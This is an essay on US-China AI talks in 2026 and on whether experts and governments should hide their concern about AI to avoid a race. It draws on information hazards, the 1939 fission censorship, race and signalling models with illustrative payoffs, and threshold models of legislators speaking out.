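Some Chinese scientists go further than their government. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, who has won computing's highest award, and Western researchers met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Chinese laboratories also test for extreme risks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

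Chinese officials who talk about AI safety may have political stability in mind. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure, according to *Китай отговори*, an article on the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. A minister who fears that chatbots will spread dissent can use the control he already has over Chinese companies, without a treaty with the United States. The article concludes that Beijing keeps domestic control separate from the international race and is not yet inclined to accept outside limits on development.

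Beijing also reacted badly when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September. In his essay, he asked for cooperation with China but also continued restrictions on the chips it can buy. A foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denied China the computing power that frontier AI requires.

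Many Chinese experts have a further reason to doubt American warnings. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries' experts, reports that in their view China has rules for AI while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some argue that a country truly worried about frontier AI would regulate its own companies before lecturing others. They also suspect that the United States proposes limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

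American experts reply that California has a law on frontier AI and that existing consumer protection rules apply too. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a federal limit would show real concern: a government without it would not adopt one. If American voters obtained such a limit, they would give Chinese officials evidence that those officials can't get from speeches.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

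The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The talks achieved little. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this was only a political statement.

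Trump's administration showed little interest in such talks during its first year. This changed in April 2026, when a Treasury official announced that AI would be on the agenda at a summit in Beijing the next month. Geopolitechs attributes much of this shift to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that AI could help criminals attack American banks. Officials were also starting to think that Chinese companies would soon have equally capable models.

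At the May summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, a Chinese spokesman confirmed (South China Morning Post, 2026). The first session was in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and scheduled another exchange for November.

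Ordinary people seem to have had little to do with starting these talks. The press reported the plan for September talks on 21 July (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026), before most of the alarming American polls, which came in September after Amodei's essay. Bessent was the most prominent American official involved, and the Chinese commerce ministry handled the first session as part of its trade talks. Some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026). Some former American officials gave another reason, that the talks could teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

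The talks therefore support the elite argument, but only slightly, because talking requires very little of governments. Even the incident channel isn't ready. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other.

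In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Five days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

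The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement is not binding and does not restrict AI training.

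### Worried American voters and an unelected Chinese leadership

If American voters start to demand limits on frontier AI while Chinese leaders go on deciding for themselves, a deal would become more likely, but the voters' demands could also weaken the American negotiator.

Chips are the obvious thing for China to ask for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Xi would accept a cap on training if the United States lifted at least 30% of its chip restrictions. An American president whose voters don't care about AI would lift no more than 20%, so there is no deal. If her voters badly want a cap, she might lift as much as 50%. That makes a deal possible, but a Chinese negotiator who reads American polls will hold out for close to 50%. Singer thinks the United States should reject any trade of chips for safety, so he would presumably consider this a bad outcome. Someone who expects uncontrolled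 AI to kill everyone might think the trade well worth making.

What voters demand also matters. If they would punish a leader for signing a treaty without strict inspections, she can accept fewer deals, which may get her better terms. But this only works if China can accept inspections. Chinese experts worry that joint testing could let American intelligence study their companies, and Geopolitechs expects Beijing to refuse any proposal that gives outsiders deep access to its models.

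The American negotiator is weakest if voters want their own companies to slow down even if China does not. Chinese leaders could then wait for an American slowdown without conceding anything. Supporters of NATO's missile decision made the same complaint about Western protesters in the early 1980s. Most of the 2026 polls asked about slowing AI down without mentioning whether China would do the same, so a politician who follows them too literally could end up in this weak bargaining position.

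However, worried American voters could give Chinese leaders a reason, which they currently lack, to expect an American promise to last. Many Chinese observers fear that Congress or a later president would undo an agreement after China had already made concessions. The midterms seem to have added to this fear. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after his party's losses. If most American voters cared about an AI treaty, a new president would risk more politically by leaving it.

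The United States would have the opposite worry about China, that leaders who can sign a treaty without public support can also break it without public support. No opposition party would accuse Xi of cheating, and a Chinese journalist who discovered a secret training run could not safely publish the story. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for about two decades under similar conditions. American senators would therefore want more inspections of China than of Britain, but inspections are what Chinese experts are most reluctant to accept.

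In 2026, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted them. Xi gave up little by calling for them while Trump was refusing, and Chinese leaders may be more or less worried than they say. If American voters pushed a president into offering a verified cap on AI training that bound both countries equally, Xi would have to accept or refuse it, and other governments would learn from his choice how much he would give up for the human control he has called for.

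## Hiding concern so as not to start a race

Chinese leaders may be more worried about AI than they say, and if so, they are not the first to hide their concern. Some people who feared AI before most politicians had thought about it chose not to alert governments, because they were afraid that a minister who learned how powerful AI could become would want to build it first.

Their dilemma is that an expert who wants to explain why superintelligence would be dangerous has to describe what it could do, such as break into computer networks or design new weapons. An official who believes that part but doubts that anyone would lose control of the system may see it as a useful weapon instead of a threat.

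### Attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011), a philosopher then at Oxford, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea or fact increases the risk, even if the idea is already "known".

Attention matters because there are many ways to do harm, and an adversary has to work out which are worth the effort. If a government often talks about defending itself against viruses, its enemies may conclude that viruses make better weapons than explosives. Similarly, a defence minister could have read about superintelligence years ago in publicly available books, but she had many other technologies to think about. A speech by a famous scientist might have made this one her top priority.

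Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He does not estimate how common or serious harms from information are, or weigh them against its benefits. His work gives people a reason to think before speaking, but it doesn't establish that silence is safer.

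### A model of a warning

A model with invented numbers can show when a warning would backfire. Suppose that a state starts a programme to build superintelligence if

V − rC − k > 0

Here V is the gain its leaders expect from superintelligence, r is their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, C is the loss from a catastrophe, and k is the cost of the programme. Let C = 100 and k = 4.

| What the leaders believe | V | r | V − rC − k | Do they start? |
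|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have barely thought about superintelligence | 3 | 1% | −2 | No |
| They half believe a warning | 20 | 10% | +6 | Yes |
| They fully believe a warning | 20 | 20% | −4 | No |
| They see the prize but have had no warning | 20 | 1% | +15 | Yes |

With C at 100, each extra percentage point of believed risk cancels one unit of prize. If the leaders half believe the warning, the prize rises by 17 units but the believed risk rises by only nine points, so they start a programme they would not have started without the warning. If they fully believe it, the believed risk rises by 19 points and they stay out.

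An expert gains nothing by staying silent with leaders who already see the prize, because their expected payoff from building is +15 and they will build anyway. A warning would stop them if they fully believed it, but not if they only half believed it. The warning could still do harm if it raised V again. If the expert's alarm convinced them that the prize was worth 40, their expected payoff would be +16 even if they believed the risk was 20%.

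Now suppose that the state loses 10 if a rival wins. If the rival is certain to win unless the state builds, holding back is worth −10 and building is worth −4, so even leaders who fully believe the warning will race. If they are sure that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 0, so they will do the same. Between these two cases, they race if they think holding back would give the rival more than a 40% chance of winning. Two governments could therefore both fully believe the warning and still race, unless each had some assurance that the other would hold back.

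The model treats a state as one person who makes a single decision, although governments usually expand their programmes gradually and could choose to build slowly. It sets the loss from a rival's victory at 10 whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI, although a catastrophe in one country could kill people in both. It also assumes that leaders learn about the prize only from the worried expert, although companies and investors have strong reasons to tell them about it.

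### Fission and the missing papers

Physicists faced a similar choice after Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in Germany in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, feared that Germany would use fission to make a bomb. The historian Spencer Weart writes that a group of physicists tried in spring 1939 to restrict knowledge of chain reactions, in which each splitting nucleus causes others to split. It took them more than a year to make the censorship fairly complete.

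Leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold their results, according to the US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, refused, apparently because an American journal had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Most physicists then went on publishing until 1940, when Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed.

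The silence may have had one important success. In 1940, Enrico Fermi's group in New York found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard, and it stayed secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a less favourable result, and German physicists gave up on graphite. Publishing the American figure might have changed their minds, though they may also have thought that pure enough graphite was too expensive.

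But the censorship also alerted a Soviet physicist. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. This is the kind of inference Bostrom warns about. The censorship itself was no secret, since TIME reported it during the war and added that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice.

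The missing papers were only one of the reasons the Soviet bomb programme started. Spies could get around the censorship. They reported on British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, credit these reports with making the Kremlin take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. The Wilson Center, in a note to a letter it published from Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, attributes Stalin's small first effort of 1942 and 1943 to both Soviet scientists and spies. The censorship also came too late to hide the idea, because Soviet scientists had read the papers that came out before it. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), Maslov wrote that research, most of it published abroad, pointed to a possible chain reaction.

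In 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which promised money for chain-reaction experiments, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. The warning thus helped to start the programme that built the first bomb. Germany may have reacted in a similar way. Werner Heisenberg, one of its leading physicists, later attributed the Nazi government's new interest in the subject to concern about an American bomb, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

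The comparison with AI is imperfect because the physicists mainly withheld measurements. A rival who lacks a measurement has to do the experiment himself, which takes time and can go wrong, as it did for Bothe. People who kept quiet about AI withheld an opinion about where the technology was heading, and an official could form the same opinion by reading what companies said about their plans.

### Silence among people worried about AI

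Before ChatGPT, one writer on AI risk was slightly against talking to governments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The writer worried that officials would invest in AGI and bring it sooner. Another writer asked people in private whether it was wise to post about AI arms races on a specialist forum. They thought it was. The writer acknowledged that governments might use the idea to curb reckless development, but still wanted careful agreement before anyone took it to them.

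OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies hurried to compete with it. By spring 2023, the writer who had been slightly against talking to governments had completely reversed position and wanted officials prepared to shut down dangerous projects within weeks of a "warning shot". In the model, V had risen without help from worried experts, so they had little left to gain by staying quiet. These individual accounts do not show how many experts kept quiet or whether any government would have listened.

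In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, argued that it would be unsafe and unethical for a company to train AGI in secret, though he had once seen more of a case for secrecy. He reasoned that fewer outside experts could help keep the system under control, and that a handful of people could gain enormous power. His argument is about what companies reveal of their progress, so an expert could accept it and still keep her fears to herself. But the point about outside help also applies to hidden fears, because outside experts can't help with a danger they haven't heard about.

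People who were willing to talk about the danger of AI might still avoid talking about slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described something close to a taboo on the subject among people who worried about extinction from AI. Grace, who studies the future of AI and surveys researchers about it, collected their reasons. Many thought a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies, letting someone worse take the lead. Others thought it hopeless to coordinate with other countries, or feared losing friends at AI companies. Few of these reasons involve a fear of advertising AI's power, so her essay is better evidence that people avoided the subject than that this fear was the cause.

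Grace thinks that good information could largely replace an agreement. She points out that hardly anyone eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because people know it would be bad for them. If building AI is that bad for the builder, governments may hold back once they understand this. But she recognises that few people are so pessimistic, and she uses simple games to show what happens when the danger is less certain.

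In these games, two players decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. If there is no danger, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each loses 10. On average, a lone builder now gets −1, two builders get −6 each, and a player who holds back while the other builds gets −10. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does.

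With her payoffs, this is true whenever the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, both players build regardless, so accurate information about a 10% risk would not stop them. Grace stresses that she made up the numbers and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of the research, so more realistic payoffs would lower the thresholds. Even so, the game raises the same difficulty as the half-believed warning, since telling governments the truth may not stop them from building if the truth is that AI will probably be fine.

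Grace also guessed that persuading the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would lead to a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a slowdown in September 2026, but they did not set a common pace. Her guess may still prove right with more time, or if more of the ten are persuaded.

### Whether a race needs aware rivals

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for the United States racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. Otherwise China would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat. But if China knows this, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres or steal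 the results.

An American government could escape this trap by hiding its project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that it could hide the data centres, energy use and supply chains. China might also hold off attacking because it thought it could win the race. In that case the race would be close, and the United States would lack the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

The argument that China is already racing also counts against silence. If China is racing, it already knows how valuable advanced AI could be, so an expert who keeps quiet hides nothing from it. Silence makes sense only if a rival has not yet noticed that value, in which case nobody can cite that rival as a reason to race.

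However, a state can start racing because it wrongly thinks its rival is aware. The Americans built the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one, but the German programme never came close to producing one. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate its neighbours could start a programme without a rival, and an expert would have good reason not to give that government the idea.

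In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, which it regards as equally disastrous, so it builds. It would stop if a warning raised its estimate of the risk of losing control above 20%, or if a treaty cut the chance of China building one to less than 10%. The treaty would work without the Americans becoming any more frightened of AI.

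Katzke and Futerman think such a treaty is possible because both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Inspections could therefore be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

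That low threshold depends on the 10, which reflects an assumption that both governments regard a race as terrible. Katzke and Futerman consider a lack of political will a bigger barrier than the technical difficulty of verification. Leaders who have heard only about the military advantage would value mutual restraint much less, and they might prefer to race even against a rival that held back. A treaty would need officials who understand the danger, and there will be fewer of them if experts keep quiet to avoid a race.

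### What rivals know about each other's progress

Even when everyone knows that AI is powerful and dangerous, information can make a race worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

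Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. A high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas for three illustrative races.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
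|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. Two teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut safety, because a small cut may decide who wins. But when the teams are less hostile and capability matters less, telling every team how capable all the teams are can be safer than telling each team only about itself.

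Perhaps the best argument for silence is that a warning could persuade another government to enter the race as a third team. In the first race, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 33% when nobody knows anyone's capability, and from 42% to 53% when everyone knows everyone's.

Otherwise, the model supports secrecy about progress more than secrecy about concern. In the model, every team already knows that the AI race is worth winning and that unsafe AI could cause a disaster, so no one is hiding their concern. A company could follow this logic and conceal its lead while warning everyone about the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust and so make an agreement hard to reach, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a treaty.

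Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very likely to decide the race, and otherwise tends to be safer. In the original model, a team with even a tiny lead is certain to win. They add luck, so a team slightly behind can still win. Teams then gain less by cutting safety, and those that learn they are far apart compete less fiercely.

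People disagree about whether small leads would decide a race to superintelligence. They might if self-improving AI could turn a lead of weeks into a permanent one. If progress depends on chips, data and several competing research ideas, luck should matter more, and it would be safer for governments to know where their rivals stand.

### When silence could have worked

An expert's silence could have prevented a race if several conditions all held. The government would have had to be unaware of how much power AI could give it, with nobody else about to point this out. A warning would have had to convince the government of AI's power but not its danger. The silence would also have had to last long enough for the delay to be useful, for example because researchers were getting better at controlling AI.

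These conditions may have held for some governments before ChatGPT, but probably not for long. DeepMind and OpenAI were openly trying to build AGI by the mid-2010s. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China published a plan to lead the field by 2030. Neither was necessarily referring to superintelligence, so both governments might still have learned something new from a detailed warning. But it would have added less to V than it could have a decade earlier.

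They do not hold for the United States and China in 2026. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Given American chip controls and the two governments' talks on AI, it is very unlikely that either government has overlooked the prize. Experts can't make Trump or Xi forget it by keeping quiet. At most, their silence can leave both men with a high V and a low r, which is the most dangerous row of the table.

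A warning could still make things worse if it impressed leaders more with AI's power than with its danger. Governments can also respond to both at once. After Claude Mythos, the Trump administration became more interested in talks with China, but it also tightened its chip controls later in the year, though it may have had other reasons for that.

Keeping technical details secret, such as a cheap method of training a dangerous system, is easier to justify, because a government that already wants superintelligence may not know how to build it. An expert can withhold the method and still say publicly that she is frightened and why. Silence about the danger itself might also make sense with a government that has no serious AI programme, though few such governments could afford to enter the race.

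Silence also has risks. When worried experts say nothing, officials and voters learn about AI mostly from people who want to sell it or use it to beat China. The support for a slowdown in the September 2026 polls came after company heads had voiced concern. Legislators who have never heard the concern will not have hired staff to study it or drafted a bill to address it, and they may need both the staff and the bill within weeks of a disaster.

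Experts who decide to speak after years of silence may also find it harder to persuade people. A senator could reasonably ask why they did not warn her earlier that AI could end the world. "We were afraid you would build it" may be an honest answer, but she would probably dislike being distrusted, and a Chinese official who already suspects that American warnings are tactical could take the answer as confirmation.

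## Hiding concern from rivals, colleagues and voters

Experts who fear starting a race have a reason to hide their worry about AI, and so do some governments and politicians. A government may not want its rival to know how badly it wants a treaty, and a senator may not want her colleagues to think her fears come from science fiction. Hidden concern is hard to document because people try not to leave evidence of it.

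### Reasons to look unworried

A state that seems desperate for an agreement can expect worse terms. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan asked for a battleship fleet 70% as large as the American one. American codebreakers read the instructions from Tokyo and learned that the Japanese delegates could settle for 60% if necessary. The Americans held out for 60% and got it. A government frightened of AI would have the same reason to hide its fear as Japan had to hide how much it would concede. The idea that any government has done so is conjecture.

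A government might also hide its concern because it expects a rival to see a chance to get ahead and speed up. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that other countries could catch up with or overtake the United States if it volunteered to limit its AI companies. A president who believed this might hide her fears to avoid encouraging Chinese developers, but this too is conjecture. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that emergency regulation would mean losing the race to China, though he may have said so because he believed it, not to hide concern.

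Some Trump administration officials may be more worried about AI than they say publicly. An unnamed industry source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director as the most concerned about AI progress running out of control. In the spring, Semafor reported, Bessent publicly described the planned talks with China as a way to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". But one anonymous source is weak evidence, and Bessent may have become more worried over the summer rather than hidden his concern in the spring.

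Officials and experts have good reason to fear seeming extreme. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior House Democrat who would speak only anonymously said that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. An adviser who wants to be invited back might therefore warn about fraud but not extinction.

Companies have a commercial reason to hide concern. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but the company then spent years publicly stressing how uncertain the science was. For AI, the best-known example is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about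 jobs too. Another witness, Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Asked again, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". A reader's comment under an essay by Leahy and Gabe, two advocates of stopping AI development, calls this a lie of omission. Altman's motive is unclear, since Blumenthal had raised jobs himself, and two weeks later Altman signed the public statement that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

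Employees can lose money by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned from the company partly to "speak more freely".

Critics also suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate their alarm. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, not because of safety. An agreed slowdown would let both companies spend less without either falling behind. This suspicion is harder to apply to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 to warn the public. He gave up his equity in the company, a costly signal that someone without his concern would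 have had little reason to send.

### Two silent governments

If two governments both hide their concern, each may decide that the other is indifferent and race against it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's model of trust shows how this can happen. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes and tests the model, and the table uses the paper's payoffs. In this illustrative application to AI, a worried state most wants both sides to stop, and an unworried state most wants to race while the other side stops.

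| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A worried state stops | 2 | −1 |
| A worried state races | 1 | 0 |
| An unworried state stops | 1 | −1 |
| An unworried state races | 2 | 0 |

An unworried state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A worried state's best choice depends on its trust, t, the probability it assigns to its rival also being worried. If it expects a worried rival to stop, stopping is worth 2t − (1 − t) and racing is worth t, so it should stop if t is at least 1/2.

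Suppose two worried governments each put the chance that the other is worried at t = 0.6, which is high enough for both to stop. Each expects a worried government to say so half the time and an unworried one never to say so. If both keep quiet, each lowers its estimate to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%, and races. Each then gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got if both had stopped.

Silence is harmful here only because each side expected some candour from the other. If both knew that worried governments never admit their concern, neither would learn anything from the other's silence, t would stay at 0.6, and both would stop.

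Speaking up would not necessarily help. An unworried government gains most when its rival stops, so it has reason to claim that it is worried too. If worried and unworried governments make the same speech, a listener learns nothing from it and t doesn't change. That is enough for two governments that start at 0.6 but not for two that start at 0.3. Semafor reported that after Trump's visit to Beijing, Senator Blumenthal said he wasn't sure China was a trustworthy partner. Another Chinese speech about AI safety would probably not change his mind.

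### What a costly signal could be

Kydd's solution is for the two states to begin with a smaller exchange, in which less is at stake than in the main agreement. Let α be the stakes of this first step as a fraction of the stakes of the main agreement. If α is too small, an unworried state will cooperate in the first step to trick its rival into stopping later. If α is too large, a worried state won't take the risk. For t below 1/2, the payoffs in the table imply that a first step separates worried states from unworried ones when

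2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

| Initial trust (t) | Smallest first step that an unworried state would refuse | Largest first step that a worried state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Some first step is always suitable, so Kydd concluded that states that really want security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But at 10% trust the range of suitable steps is very narrow, and two governments would struggle to agree that a proposed step was worth between 20% and 25% of an AI treaty.

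Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the main round. They privately assigned each player a set of preferences. As Kydd predicted, pairs who both preferred mutual cooperation cooperated most often when the first step was neither trivial nor very risky. They still cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When players started with a one-in-three chance that their partner was cooperative, such pairs failed to cooperate in the main round 60 to 80% of the time, even with a well-chosen first step. Governments have more time and better information than students in a laboratory, but they have more to lose if they are wrong.

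As a first step on AI, an American president could temporarily stop the largest domestic training runs, say for three months, and invite China to do the same. If the Chinese companies were eight months behind and carried on, she would give up more than a third of the American lead. A president who thought AI was harmless would be unlikely to do this. A one-week halt would give up so little of the lead that it would be almost no evidence that she was worried, while a year-long halt could put China ahead.

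A state could instead accept inspection first, for example by letting foreign experts monitor one large data centre. A state that planned to cheat would have the most to lose from this. The offer would be especially informative if it came from China, whose experts are very reluctant to let outsiders in. The United States would learn much less from a refusal, because a sincere government may also fear spies.

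Kydd has studied Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. In August 1985, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The next summer, it let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near its main test site. The Reagan administration kept testing and dismissed the halt as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. If the Americans were right about the timing, the Soviet Union gave up little in the early months of the halt, but by the end it had gone a year and a half without testing.

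A domestic safety law is a less risky first step, since a country that makes its own companies test their models gets safer models whatever its rival does. But the law is a weaker signal of concern, because a government might pass it just to protect consumers.

*Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on reassurance between adversaries, argues that leaders judge whether to believe a signal by whether the leaders who sent it have put their own political position at risk, not just by what the signal required them to give up. Public concern has two opposite effects on this judgment. If American voters are demanding a halt, a president who orders one may only be trying to win votes, so China learns less about what she thinks. But China can also see that she would lose votes by restarting, and that may matter more to it than her sincerity.

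*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows that leaders can sometimes reveal their intentions just by announcing them, if businesses then make expensive changes in expectation of an agreement. For example, a president's promise to cap AI training would be more credible if investors cancelled data centres in response than if they ignored it, because her country would have lost investment.

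### Legislators who wait for one another

Worried people within a single government may misread each other in the same way. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person holds privately. In his model, a person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of betraying her own beliefs. Joining the opposition becomes more rewarding as it grows, so people who hate their government may support it in public until enough others have joined the opposition.

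This can make a government look much safer than it is. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but 16 months later he was in exile. Kuran applied the same idea to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising.

His model assumes that one person has almost no influence on the outcome. That is reasonable for a citizen of Tehran but less so for a US senator, whose vote could decide whether a treaty passes. A senator therefore has an extra reason to speak up, though she may still prefer to wait until others do.

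*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how much a group's behavior can depend on how many others each member waits for. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. Ten legislators who are all privately worried about AI might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The one with a threshold of 0 gives a speech, which prompts the one with a threshold of 1 to give another. Those two speeches prompt the next legislator, and soon all ten have spoken.

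If the second legislator's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten are as worried as before. Yet a journalist would report ten alarmed legislators in the first case and only one in the second. As Granovetter warns, it is risky to infer what individuals think from what the group does.

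Real people are less predictable than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a little randomness in people's behavior can restart a process that would otherwise stall, especially in large groups. If any one of the nine silent legislators lets her worry slip in an interview, two people have spoken, and the other eight follow. If each silent legislator has a 5% chance of letting her worry slip in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 37% with nine silent legislators and more than 99% with 99.

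### How public concern lowers thresholds

Visible public concern makes it safer for a legislator to speak, because she can expect some voters to approve. Suppose it lowers every threshold above zero by one. Two legislators in the stalled group now need only one speech before they speak, and the total rises from one speech to ten again, though nobody has become more worried. Public concern may therefore be needed even where there is plenty of elite concern, because it lets legislators who are already worried say so. In the earlier model of a leader's choice, L would have been higher all along than her speeches suggested.

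Public concern can help a legislator only if she can see it. Letters, protests and local votes on data centres are hard for her to miss, but she won't see worries that voters mention only to their families.

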